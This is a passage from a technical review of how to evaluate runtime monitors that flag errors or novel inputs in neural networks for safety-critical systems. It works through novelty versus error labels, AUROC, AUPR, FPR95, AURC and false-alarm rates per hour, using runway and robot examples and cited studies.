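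A perfect novelty detector flags every novel frame and no familiar one, so it detects v, or 75%, of violations, with a false-alarm rate of 7.3%. A monitor can exceed 75% only by flagging violations on familiar frames, all of which count as false alarms under the novelty label. The same arithmetic applies if wrong outputs or closed-loop failures replace violations.

### The ceiling on real networks

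Guérin and colleagues measured this ceiling for wrong outputs. They tested two network designs on each of 27 pairings of familiar and novel images, for a total of 54 scenarios. In each scenario, they used the known novelty labels to simulate a perfect novelty detector, then scored it by whether it caught the network's errors. When the novel images came from new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. It missed a larger share when the novel images were altered or adversarial versions of familiar ones. Its alarms on new classes were necessarily all correct, but many of its alarms on altered images were false.

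The 93% depends on how many novel images the test contains. One of the tested networks classified 93.7% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, leaving 630 errors on familiar images. If the evaluator adds 10,000 images from new classes, v is 10,000 out of 10,630, or 94%. With 1,000 such images, v falls to 61%. Novel inputs are probably much rarer in operation than in these tests, so a perfect novelty detector would usually catch a smaller share of the errors there.

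Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. Two used hidden-layer values. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image is from the average of its class, and Outside-the-Box checks whether the values fall inside boxes drawn around the training data. The other four used the network's outputs: softmax confidence, a related measure called the energy score, and a version of each that first clips unusually large hidden-layer values (ReAct). For each pair of monitors, the researchers used a statistical test to check whether one consistently beat the other across the 54 scenarios.

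Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest detection rate under the error label but not under the novelty label, and the benefit of ReAct was easiest to see under the error label. This is good evidence that the label affects comparisons, although the results did not completely reverse as they did in the invented example. The 54 scenarios also reuse the same three familiar datasets, so they provide less independent evidence than 54 unrelated scenarios would.

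Guérin and colleagues also tested their advice to fit monitors without misclassified training images. Under the error label, this raised Outside-the-Box's average detection rate from 75% to 77%, while its precision stayed at about 68%.

### One set of alarms, two labels

Guerin and colleagues, who ran the pedestrian simulation, also scored two simple monitors under both labels. They trained a small network to 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and changed the brightness of the test images to create novel ones. Both monitors used the same method to detect unusual images, but one applied it to the classifier's hidden-layer values and the other to those of a separate autoencoder.

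Under the error label, the reported shares imply that the autoencoder monitor had a detection rate of 57% and a false-alarm rate of 45%. For the monitor that used the classifier's own values, both rates were 23%, so it did no better than flagging images at random. Under the novelty label, the autoencoder monitor caught far more of the altered images than the other monitor. The autoencoder monitor therefore had the higher detection rate under both labels, but it looked good only under the novelty label.

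The weighted average explains the autoencoder monitor's modest result on errors. If half the test images had altered brightness, the reported figures imply that the monitor flagged 69% of the altered images and 29% of the others. The network would have got about 44% of the altered images and 21% of the others wrong, so about 68% of its errors would have been on altered images. A monitor that responded only to brightness would then detect 0.68 × 0.69 + 0.32 × 0.29 = 56% of the errors, with a false-alarm rate of 45%. The actual rates were almost the same. Like monitor A, the autoencoder monitor seems to have caught errors only because they were more common among the unusual images it tended to flag.

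### Moving the tolerance

For a network that estimates a distance, an evaluator can change the labels just by moving the tolerance. Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Norms*, study monitors for such networks and count an output as a positive when its error exceeds a threshold ε. They show that the best possible monitor ranks each input x by

P(error > ε | x)

the probability that the error on that input exceeds the threshold. The ideal ranking therefore depends on ε.

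Suppose the taxiing network is always 1 m off on dim frames. On frames with a certain runway marking, it is exactly right 80% of the time and 3 m off the other 20%. If a frame is labelled positive when the error exceeds 0.5 m, all of the dim frames and 20% of the marked frames are positive, so the best monitor gives dim frames the higher score. If the threshold is 1.3 m, none of the dim frames are positive but 20% of the marked frames still are, so the same monitor ranks the two groups in the wrong order.

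Results on real data are mixed. Altieri and colleagues compared monitors at several tolerances. In most cases, the best monitors came from the same family, which estimates how widely the network's error could vary on a given input. *SpatialUQ* (2026) found larger changes on chest X-rays, where it graded each prediction by the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. When the threshold is the median score, half of all predictions count as failures, many of them only slightly wrong. As the threshold became stricter, scores based on disagreement improved slightly, while softmax-based confidence and a dropout method got worse.

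Neither study took its thresholds from a controller's error bound, so they don't show how much monitor rankings would change between tolerances of, say, 1.0 m and 1.6 m on a runway. But they give evaluators a reason to check, and rescoring stored errors at a new tolerance takes almost no work.

### Softmax confidence in a large comparison

Jaeger and colleagues ran a much broader comparison on six image datasets, including wildlife camera photographs and microscope images of tissue. They tested 12 scores on conventional image networks and nine on vision transformers (a newer design) pre-trained on ImageNet. The test images covered familiar data, new varieties of known classes, 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and entirely new classes.

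Their metric was the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To calculate it, an evaluator accepts images one by one, starting with the least suspicious, and tracks the error rate among those accepted so far. AURC is the average of that error rate over all levels of acceptance, so lower is better. It falls when the network makes fewer errors and when the monitor ranks those errors last.

No published method beat softmax confidence across all the tests. Either the plain softmax score or its average over 50 passes with dropout was best or close to best on every familiar test set and every kind of shift except new classes. A feature-space distance did better in some tests of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100.

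| Test images | AURC, softmax confidence | AURC, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Every row counts wrong answers as positives, so the best score changes because the images differ, not because the label does. In the last three rows, Jaeger and colleagues left out errors on familiar images, which makes the novelty and error labels identical. A researcher who tested only on new classes could therefore conclude that distance is the better score, and switching from novelty labels to error labels would not reveal the problem. The test would also need to include errors on familiar images, as well as corrupted images.

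Even on new classes, distance did not always do better. When some animals in the wildlife photographs were held out as new classes, softmax confidence had the better AURC, at 26.7% compared with 36.0% for distance. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that novelty methods do best when the new images are very unlike the familiar ones, and mostly lose their lead when the new classes resemble the familiar ones.

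ConfidNet is a real example from the study of a monitor that benefits from a weaker network. It trains an extra component to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. On CIFAR-100, it had a higher AUROC for errors than the softmax score averaged over dropout passes. But dropout had also made the classifier more accurate. On AURC, which reflects that accuracy, the dropout method did better, scoring 6.7% against ConfidNet's 7.3% (lower is better).

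Numerical precision can also change which monitor looks best. When a network is very confident, the computer may round its highest probability to exactly 1, and softmax confidence can then no longer rank those images. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching from the usual 32-bit numbers to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC of softmax confidence for errors from 86% to 95%. A study that uses 32-bit numbers could easily place softmax confidence below a worse monitor.

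*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports a similar result for errors on familiar images from CIFAR-10. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.923, while distance from the average of the predicted class had 0.822. Combining softmax confidence, a second confidence measure and distance gave 0.881, so adding the distance made detection worse. The study was small, with one network, one training run and a deliberately simple distance score. It used no novel images, so it supports only the familiar-image part of Jaeger and colleagues' findings.

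### Keeping the label and changing the test mix

Many comparisons change the label and the images together. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* trained two networks on CIFAR-100, one in the standard way and one with CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into each other. The standard network's softmax confidence ranked errors on familiar images better, but the CutMix network was better at detecting handwritten digits as novel. The two tests used different labels, images and scores, so we can't attribute the reversal to the label alone.

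An evaluator has to keep the label fixed to isolate the effect of the test mix. In the 10,000-frame example, suppose a monitor C flags 98% of the violations on novel frames and 20% of those on familiar frames. It detects 79% of all violations, compared with 85% for monitor B. Now suppose a second test set has 5,000 novel and 5,000 familiar frames, with violations as common within each group as before. The share of violations on novel frames rises from 75% to 96%. C now detects 95% of all violations and B detects 92%, although the label and the monitors' behaviour within each group have not changed.

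Under the violation label, monitor B does better than monitor A at these thresholds for any mix of novel and familiar frames, because it flags more of the violations and fewer of the harmless frames in both groups. When the rates are reported separately for each group, readers can check whether one monitor does better for every mix, and work out the result for the mix they expect in operation.

The landing experiment by Dario and colleagues is a real example, because they used the same error label on original and corrupted images. Their novelty monitor measured four properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and flagged the image if any value was extreme for the training data. The other monitor checked values computed near the network's output. The table gives rates calculated from their results for the original images, the images with the strongest noise, and two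 mixtures of these sets.

| Share of noisy images | Novelty monitor: detection rate | Novelty monitor: false-alarm rate | Output monitor: detection rate | Output monitor: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| 1% | 23% | 19% | 19% | 8% |
| 50% | 84% | 34% | 9% | 15% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

With few noisy images, the output monitor is better because it catches about as many errors with less than half the false alarms. In the even mixture, the novelty monitor looks far better, and the output monitor does worse than random flagging. But the novelty monitor barely separates right from wrong outputs within either kind of image, since it flags every noisy image and flags original images at almost the same rate whether the network is right or wrong. Its apparent skill in the even mixture comes from the difference in the network's error rate, which is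 82% on the noisy images and 20% on the originals.

That skill is still useful if heavy noise occurs in operation, since rejecting every noisy image prevents many errors. Dario and colleagues accept the high rejection rate because they expect such corruption to be rare. But if it is rare, the 1% row better reflects everyday performance than the 50% row.

### When a ranking by AUROC survives a new mix

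A monitor can have a higher AUROC than another in every group but a lower AUROC on the combined data, because the metric also compares positives from one group with negatives from another. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives a construction that is easy to apply to weather.

Suppose half the frames in clear weather, rain and fog are positives. Monitor X separates positives from negatives perfectly within each kind of weather, but it scores every rain frame above every clear one and every fog frame above every rain one. Its AUROC is 1 in each kind of weather. If the test contains equal numbers of all three, a random positive and a random negative come from the same weather a third of the time, and X orders them correctly. The rest of the time the weather determines the order, which is right in half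 of the cases. The AUROC is therefore

1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.67

A monitor Y that has an AUROC of 0.71 regardless of the weather would score lower than X in each kind of weather but higher on the full mixture. X has an AUROC of at least 0.75 on any mixture of just two kinds of weather, so testing each kind separately and then every pair would not reveal the reversal.

Movahhedrad and colleagues looked for such reversals among four confidence scores computed from the same ImageNet classifier. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to 1,000 photographs at three strengths and compared each pair of scores at each strength, making 18 comparisons. When they grouped the corruptions into noise, blur, weather and digital effects, one score won in all four groups in 15 of the comparisons. All 15 wins held on separate photographs for every mixture of the groups. When they treated the 15 corruptions separately,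 one score won under every corruption in 14 comparisons. Ten of those wins held for every mixture, three remained unresolved, and one reversed by at least 0.05. Rankings of closely related scores can therefore be quite stable, but these comparisons don't test whether the same is true of less similar monitors, such as softmax confidence and an autoencoder.

Reversals were more common when Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 uncertainty scores for detecting wrong answers, using 11,019 answers that a language model gave in four question-answering tasks. In 239 pairs of scores, one score beat the other in all four tasks, but in 66 of those pairs the order reversed for some mixture of the tasks. All 66 reversals disappeared after the researchers adjusted each score to have nearly the same distribution in every task. A taxiing monitor could do something similar by comparing each score with past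 scores from the same weather, but it would first have to recognise the weather.

These reversals were also tested under three definitions of a correct answer. Of the 62 found in one half of the data, 55 recurred in the other half under the original definition, but only 13 recurred under all three.

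## Why AUROC can mislead, and what a fixed low false-alarm rate shows

The reversals that Movahhedrad and colleagues found came from changing the mix of test data. Even with one test set and one set of labels, AUROC can give the wrong monitor the higher score, because it averages the detection rate over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%, while an aircraft can tolerate only a narrow range of low rates.

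### What AUROC does well

AUROC, as explained earlier, is the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) gives the formula for their two scores, S⁺ and S⁻, as

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

The second term counts a tie as half a success, so a monitor that gives every image the same score gets 0.5.

AUROC needs no threshold, so researchers can use it to compare scores on different scales. It also doesn't depend on how common positives are. Doubling the number of negatives of the same kind leaves its expected value unchanged, which is useful when nobody knows how often violations will occur in operation. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, uses AUROC as its main metric partly for this reason, but it also reports errors at a set threshold and the delay before an alarm.

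AUROC is also fairly stable on small test sets, because it uses every pair of a positive and a negative. The invented test in the first section had 50 positives and 950 negatives, which make 47,500 pairs. By a common approximation, its AUROC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Its 80% detection rate is calculated from only the 50 positive images and has a standard error of about 6 points.

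### Two monitors whose curves cross

Suppose monitors A and B have ROC curves made of straight segments through these points.

| False-alarm rate | A: detection rate | B: detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 60% | 5% |
| 20% | 68% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A's curve has only one bend, at 1%, and the value at 20% lies on the line from there to the upper-right corner. The areas are

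A: ½ × 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × (0.60 + 1)/2 = 0.795

B: ½ × 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.19 × (0.05 + 0.95)/2 + 0.80 × (0.95 + 1)/2 = 0.875

B's AUROC is 8 points higher than A's, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, B catches 5% of the positives and A catches 60%. The curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 14%, and B catches more than A only above that rate. The part of the plot below 1% is so narrow that it can add at most 0.01 to AUROC, even for a monitor that catches every positive there.

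Real monitors show milder versions of this. *TRIM* tested monitors that check one to eight successive frames for signs that a laser-based detector has missed an object. With two or more frames, AUROC stayed between 0.692 and 0.697, but the false-alarm rate at 95% detection ranged from 77% to 83%. The four-frame version had a better AUROC than the single-frame version (0.692 against 0.679), but at 95% detection both raised false alarms on 83% of the negatives.

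The best version of the monitor in the study reached an AUROC of 0.704. To catch half of the frames with a missed object, it had to flag 24% of the frames without one. At the dataset's two labelled frames a second, that is about 1,460 false alarms an hour, which is hard to guess from the AUROC. The study presents the monitor as a low-compute supplementary signal, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

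A score that is useless as a warning can also have a high AUROC. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested monitors for robot arms that follow written instructions. Every failed run in their data lasted until the 220-step time limit, while successful runs ended sooner. A score that only counted elapsed time therefore reached an AUROC of 1.000. The AUROC of one of the real monitors, which counts the time since the arm last moved appreciably, fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when they scored only the early part of each run.

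### From a percentage to alarms per hour

At 10 frames a second, a monitor processes 36,000 frames an hour. If nearly all of them are negatives, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 360 false alarms an hour. One false alarm an hour would require a rate of about 0.003%.

A's 60% detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate is not yet good enough for an aircraft that brakes to a stop at the first alarm. If false alarms were independent, that aircraft would taxi for about ten seconds on average before one stopped it. On the straight segment of A's curve from that point to the origin, the detection rate at one false alarm an hour is under 0.2%. A real curve may bend sharply in this region, so an evaluator has to measure it there and plot it with a logarithmic false-alarm axis, because an ordinary ROC plot won't show the bend.

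If π is the share of frames that are positives, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Suppose violations occur in 0.1% of frames, so an hour of 36,000 frames contains 36 violating frames. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, A catches about 22 of them and raises about 360 false alarms. Its precision is about 6%, so roughly 16 of every 17 alarms are false. B's precision at the same false-alarm rate is 0.5%. A reader can redo this calculation for any violation rate π using D and F at the chosen threshold.

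These figures count frames, but errors tend to cluster in successive frames. The 36 violating frames might all belong to one 3.6-second episode, in which case flagging 22 of them would catch the only episode in that hour. *TRIM* gives some indirect evidence of clustering. Its four-frame monitor predicted missed objects 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as current ones (AUROCs of 0.687 and 0.692), and the paper notes that persistent errors may be part of the reason.

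False alarms cluster too, so it helps to count separate alarms instead of flagged frames. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) does this for a monitor that uses the electric current of AI chips to check what they are computing. An alarm starts when the monitor has flagged three of five consecutive time windows, and ends after five unflagged windows in a row. The study reports how many alarms start per hour and the share of time spent in alarm.

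How much such a rule helps depends on how the false flags cluster. If a monitor flags 1% of negative frames independently, three flags within five frames are rare, and the 360 false flags an hour become about one alarm every five hours. If the same flags come in unbroken runs of 36 frames, the rule still gives ten alarms an hour. The rule can also delay true alarms. If the score first passes the threshold at the first violation, the alarm comes at least two frames later, which is too late for the safety proof of Sinha and colleagues.

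### Two metrics called "FPR at 95% TPR"

Many papers also report a metric at one fixed threshold, usually called "FPR at 95% TPR" or FPR95. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that researchers use this name for two different metrics, depending on which class they call positive.

*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) treats familiar inputs as positive, so a true positive is a familiar input that the monitor lets through and a false positive is a novel one. FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that the monitor misses when its threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs through, which is a false-alarm rate of 5%.

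*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) treats novel inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the false-alarm rate when the monitor catches 95% of the novel inputs. Lower is better for both metrics, but they can rank two monitors in opposite orders, as they do for A and B.

| Metric | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Positives missed at a 5% false-alarm rate | 38% | 76% |
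| False-alarm rate at 95% detection | 88% | 20% |

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues made up two monitors that have the same AUROC, 84.7%, but which one is better depends on the operating point. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the first misses 46% of novel inputs and the second misses 80%. When both are set to detect 95% of novel inputs, the second is better, with a false-alarm rate of 46% compared with 61% for the first.

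Recent papers still define FPR95 inconsistently. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, defines it as the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, calls novel inputs positive but sets the threshold where 95% of the familiar data is correctly classified. *GOLD* (2025) describes the metric one way at the start of a paragraph and the other way at the end. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* avoids the confusion by giving both definitions and saying which one it uses.

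For a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms, only the miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is informative. Dang and colleagues give this metric a clearer name, "FNR@95TNR", meaning the false-negative rate at a 95% true-negative rate. That still allows a 5% false-alarm rate, which is very high for a runway because it produces 1,800 false alarms an hour at 10 frames a second.

### AUPR depends on the share of positives

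AUPR, which Hendrycks and Gimpel reported alongside AUROC, averages precision over all detection rates. An evaluator sorts the test cases from highest score to lowest and, at each new score, calculates the precision P and detection rate R of flagging everything down to that point:

AUPR = Σ (Rⱼ − Rⱼ₋₁) Pⱼ

The precision terms change with the share of positives, so *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* reports AUPR separately for each share. For A and B, the values are:

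| Share of positives | A: AUPR | B: AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 0.035 | 0.005 |

A has the highest AUPR in every row, and its lead grows as positives become rarer. When positives are rare, false alarms outnumber them unless the false-alarm rate is very low, so most of the AUPR comes from the low-false-alarm end of the ROC curve. For this reason, *What Information Matters?* (2026) says that AUPR is better suited to rare novel inputs and that AUROC can look too optimistic there.

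McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show mathematically in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUPR is not always the better metric when positives are rare, and that it can unduly favour improvements in groups where positives are more common. If most violations occur in rain, for example, an improvement in rain could raise AUPR more than an equal improvement on clear mornings, when the monitor may have to catch the rarer errors caused by runway markings.

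AUPR also averages over thresholds that an aircraft would never use. At a 95% detection rate, A flags 88% of all harmless frames, and this still counts towards its AUPR. Precision at the chosen threshold, calculated for a realistic share of positives, is easier to interpret. The same detector can also score below chance on AUROC and above chance on AUPR. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, where positives and negatives are equally common and chance is therefore 0.5 on both metrics, a detector called CUSUM scored 0.495 on AUROC and 0.556 on AUPR.

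### Partial AUROC and the threshold curve

Partial AUROC measures the area under the ROC curve only up to a maximum false-alarm rate. Dividing by that maximum gives the average detection rate in the range. With a maximum of 1%, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.025. This average depends less on a single threshold than the detection rate at exactly 1% does, but someone still has to choose the maximum. A scores higher than B for any maximum up to about 31%, and B scores higher beyond that.

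Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to AUROC for another reason. Two monitors can both have a perfect AUROC of 1 even if one leaves a wide gap between the scores of familiar and novel inputs and the other leaves almost none. With almost no gap, a small error in setting the threshold causes many mistakes. They propose the area under the threshold curve, or AUTC, instead. To compute it, they plot the false-alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold, for scores between 0 and 1, and average the areas under the two curves. A lower AUTC is better. Two of their invented monitors with a perfect AUROC have AUTCs of 5% and 43%.

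The areas have a simple interpretation. The area under the false-alarm curve equals the average score of the negatives, and the area under the miss curve equals one minus the average score of the positives. Therefore

AUTC = ½ (average negative score + 1 − average positive score)

AUTC can't replace measuring detection at a fixed false-alarm rate. For example, two monitors that give every positive a score of 0.9 can both have an AUTC of 0.10. The first gives every negative 0.1, so it separates the classes perfectly. The second gives 90% of the negatives 0 and the remaining 10% a score of 1, so it can't catch any positives without a false-alarm rate of at least 10%.

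Rescaling the scores also changes AUTC. If all negatives score 0.40 and all positives 0.45, AUTC is 0.475. Stretching the scale so that these scores become 0 and 1 reduces AUTC to 0 without changing which images the monitor can separate. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and leave open whether wider gaps between scores make monitors more robust in practice. They recommend reporting AUTC alongside the error rates at a fixed threshold. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, reports AUTC alongside AUROC and FPR95.

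### Who chooses the rate

A defender of AUROC can object that the choice of a fixed false-alarm rate is also arbitrary. Monitor A looks much better at 1%, but B does at 20%. A researcher who has seen both curves could report whichever rate favors the monitor they prefer.

The objection has less force if the rate comes from the task and the researcher sets it before seeing the results. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues show how to derive one. In their set-up, an alarm stops the robot arm, which then resets and tries again. Early alarms on failing runs save time, while alarms on successful runs waste a reset and a new attempt. Let p be the share of runs that fail. The monitor breaks even at a false-alarm rate of

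f* = p/(1 − p) × (average saving per failing run) / (cost per false alarm)

The evaluation measured savings and losses in resets. For one robot controller, 13.7% of runs failed. The monitor that counts time without movement caught 88% of these failures, but late, so it saved only 0.079 resets per failing run. Each false alarm meant a loss of 1.24 resets. There were 0.159 failed runs for every successful one, so the break-even false-alarm rate was 0.159 × 0.079 / 1.24, or about 1% of successful runs. The monitor stopped 7.25% of them, so the robot would have done better without it. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at the first step would have broken even at a false-alarm rate of only about 3%.

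These rates are per run. A typical successful run contained about 12 checks, so if false alarms were independent, the rate per check would have to be below about 0.1%. Errors have different consequences on an aircraft, where a missed violation is a safety matter that no one would measure in resets. But an operator can still set a false-alarm rate per frame by dividing the tolerable number of unnecessary stops per hour by the number of frames per hour.

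### How many negatives a low rate requires

Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many negatives. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n independent negatives, the 95% upper limit on its true false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Zero false alarms in 3,000 negatives therefore only shows that the rate is probably below 0.1%, which at 10 frames a second could still mean 36 false alarms an hour. To show a rate below one an hour, the evaluator needs about 108,000 independent negatives with no false alarms. Frames from the same recording are far from independent, so three hours of video is not enough, even though it contains that many frames.

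*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports a driving monitor that raised no false alarms in 100 normal simulated scenarios. Using a slightly stricter method than the 3/n rule, the study calculates an upper limit of 3.6% on the true false-alarm rate and calls this strong evidence of reliability. The evidence is weaker than that, because the result is also consistent with a monitor that interrupts one ordinary drive in 28. The detection rate is also uncertain. The monitor caught 29 of 31 failures (94%), and a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 79% to 99%.

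The evaluator also has to estimate the threshold from a sample, so the true false-alarm rate can differ from the target. According to Novello and colleagues, if the evaluator uses n familiar images to set the threshold for a target rate τ, the true rate follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)τ rounded down. They confirmed this with 53 sets of 10,000 photographs of house numbers. With 1,000 images and a target of 1%, the formula gives a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. At 10 frames a second, that is about 170 to 610 false alarms an hour.

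AUROC is also uncertain when it is estimated from a limited number of negatives. Novello and colleagues corrected the false-alarm rates used to compute it so that, with 99% confidence, none was below the true rate. This usually lowered AUROC by 1 to 2 points on a standard set of image benchmarks, where the best method often leads by less than a point. The correction was generally larger on smaller datasets. The relative uncertainty is greater at low false-alarm rates, where only a few of the highest-scoring negatives determine the threshold.

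A statistical model can reduce the need for data. The landing monitor that Valentin and colleagues adapted from satellite navigation checks whether the estimated runway corners fit the known shape of the runway. It divides each mismatch by the network's predicted uncertainty and adds up the squares. If the errors follow a normal distribution with that uncertainty, the total follows a chi-squared distribution. With four corners, the total would exceed 9.2 in 1% of images and 21 in one image in 36,000. However, the second figure depends on the model being right about extremely rare errors, and confirming that takes as much data as measuring the rate directly.

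### Thresholds that do not carry over

Even an accurate threshold may give a different false-alarm rate on other data. Dang and colleagues studied this with four monitoring methods on six image classifiers, 24 monitors in all, under the error label. They tested each monitor on familiar images mixed with one of nine threats: new classes, altered images or adversarial attacks. For each combination, they set the threshold on four kinds of data:

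- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat used in the test
- familiar images and examples of the other eight threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats

They also used two rules to choose the threshold, for a total of 1,728 experiments. One rule maximised F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. In preliminary experiments, this rule set the threshold so low that the monitor rejected every test image in 116 of 864 cases. They therefore balanced the data by repeating examples of the rarer class. The other rule maximised the g-mean, the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of negatives that pass.

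They describe one case in detail, a feature-space distance score for CIFAR-10 under an adversarial attack. Its AUROC was 0.848 throughout.

| Data used to set the threshold | Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | Balanced F1 | 97% | 45% | 42% |
| Familiar only | g-mean | 91% | 32% | 49% |
| Familiar and the tested attack | g-mean | 88% | 29% | 51% |
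| Familiar and other threats | g-mean | 61% | 16% | 57% |

Dang and colleagues picked this case because the results varied most among monitors with an AUROC above 0.8, so it is an extreme example. Across all the experiments, thresholds worked best when the researchers set them using examples of the threat in the test. Operators can't count on having such examples, since monitors exist partly to catch unexpected threats. Adding examples of many other threats did not make up for not having examples of the tested one. When the threat was unknown, the best approach was to use only familiar images and maximise the g-mean.

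That advice suits a system for which detection and availability matter about equally, but it would be poor advice for a taxiing aircraft. The g-mean is 0.87 for B at a false-alarm rate of 20% and 0.77 for A at 1%, so following it would mean choosing B, with 7,200 false alarms an hour. Dang and colleagues also compared the g-mean with the usual practice of letting 95% of negatives pass, and found that the g-mean gave higher detection rates but lower precision and more false alarms.

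DeVries and Taylor had earlier suggested setting the threshold by using the familiar images a classifier gets wrong as stand-ins for novel images. For their own confidence score, this increased the average of the miss rate and false-alarm rate by 1 to 2 percentage points on three networks. The thresholds were always cautious, so they caught more novel inputs but raised more false alarms.

Setting the threshold on familiar images fixes the false-alarm rate, but the detection rate can still vary between novel datasets. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues set one CIFAR-10 monitor, ODIN, to a false-alarm rate of 5% and tested it on three novel datasets. It missed 4% of one set of object photographs, 11% of a set of scenes and 51% of a set of house numbers. When they also used a separate novel dataset to choose the threshold, it missed only 17% of the house numbers, but the false-alarm rate rose to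 20%. They recommend using the same threshold for every test set, because an operator can't adjust it for each kind of novel image.

The false-alarm rate can also drift when the ordinary inputs change. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set their thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but one monitor averaged 26.5% on new data, although it ranked failures well. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), another study of robot monitors, found that a fixed method gave false-alarm rates between 8% and 23%, depending on the test suite. Its own method, which adjusts the threshold after each successful run, kept the rates between 8% and 9%, but they rose to between 19% and 37% when several changes occurred together.

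The study reports no false-alarm rate for its real robot because five calibration runs were too few to set a threshold for a 10% rate. Even with the threshold at the highest of the five scores, the next run would exceed it one time in six on average, or about 17%. By the same reasoning, a 1% target requires at least 99 runs.

Adjusting the threshold during operation can make the monitor miss failures. In the study, when the threshold was updated after every run, including failures, high scores from failing runs pushed it up. On one test suite, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but the monitor caught only 29% of failing runs, compared with 94% when it learned only from successful runs.

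## Metrics that count missed hazards and lost availability

The monitor in the invented runway test from the first section has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. It lets a wrong estimate through on 1% of all images if the network gets 5% of its estimates wrong, and on 4% if the network gets 20% wrong. The detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both cases, although the aircraft acts on four times as many wrong estimates in the second. The rates also don't reflect how serious each mistake is, so missing an error that takes the aircraft off the runway counts the same as missing a harmless one.

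Some metrics account for the network's error rate by tracking errors among the outputs that the monitor accepts. Others compare the safety and usefulness of the whole system with and without the monitor.

### Errors among accepted outputs

*Coverage* is the share of outputs that the monitor accepts, and *selective risk* is the error rate among them. A risk–coverage curve shows how one changes with the other. The area under it is AURC, the metric from the earlier comparison of softmax confidence with other scores. Gogulapati writes it as

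AURC = (1/N) Σ Rₖ

where Rₖ is the error rate among the k least suspicious of N images.

Suppose a network gets three of five images right, and the monitor sorts them as follows.

| Images accepted | Newest image | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | Right | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | Wrong | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | Right | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | Wrong | 2 | 40% |

The AURC is the average of the last column, 0.197. A perfect monitor would put both errors last and score 0.13, which is above zero because the curve ends with every image accepted, including the errors. A better network also lowers the AURC. If the network had got the fifth image right, the AURC would be 0.157 with the monitor's order unchanged.

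That sensitivity to the network is the main reason Jaeger and colleagues prefer AURC. They wanted one score that works for any monitor, uses the network's actual errors, and includes any effect the monitor has on the network's accuracy. AURC meets all three requirements and has a built-in weighting of accuracy and ranking. They rejected negative log-likelihood, a common score for predicted probabilities, because it also measures whether the probabilities are numerically right and can't score a monitor that outputs a distance. They accept that some applications call for scoring only a limited range of coverage, or a single point on the curve.

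### The objection to AURC

Two years later, three of that study's four authors helped write a critique of the metric, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. In it, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) consider selective risk at a fixed threshold a valid measure. For a patient, for example, it is the chance that an accepted diagnosis is wrong. They object to averaging it over all thresholds, because an error near the top of the ranking then counts far too much.

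Two more monitors for the five-image example show the problem.

| Monitor | Order, least suspicious first | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Wrong, right, right, right, wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Q | Right, wrong, wrong, right, right | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

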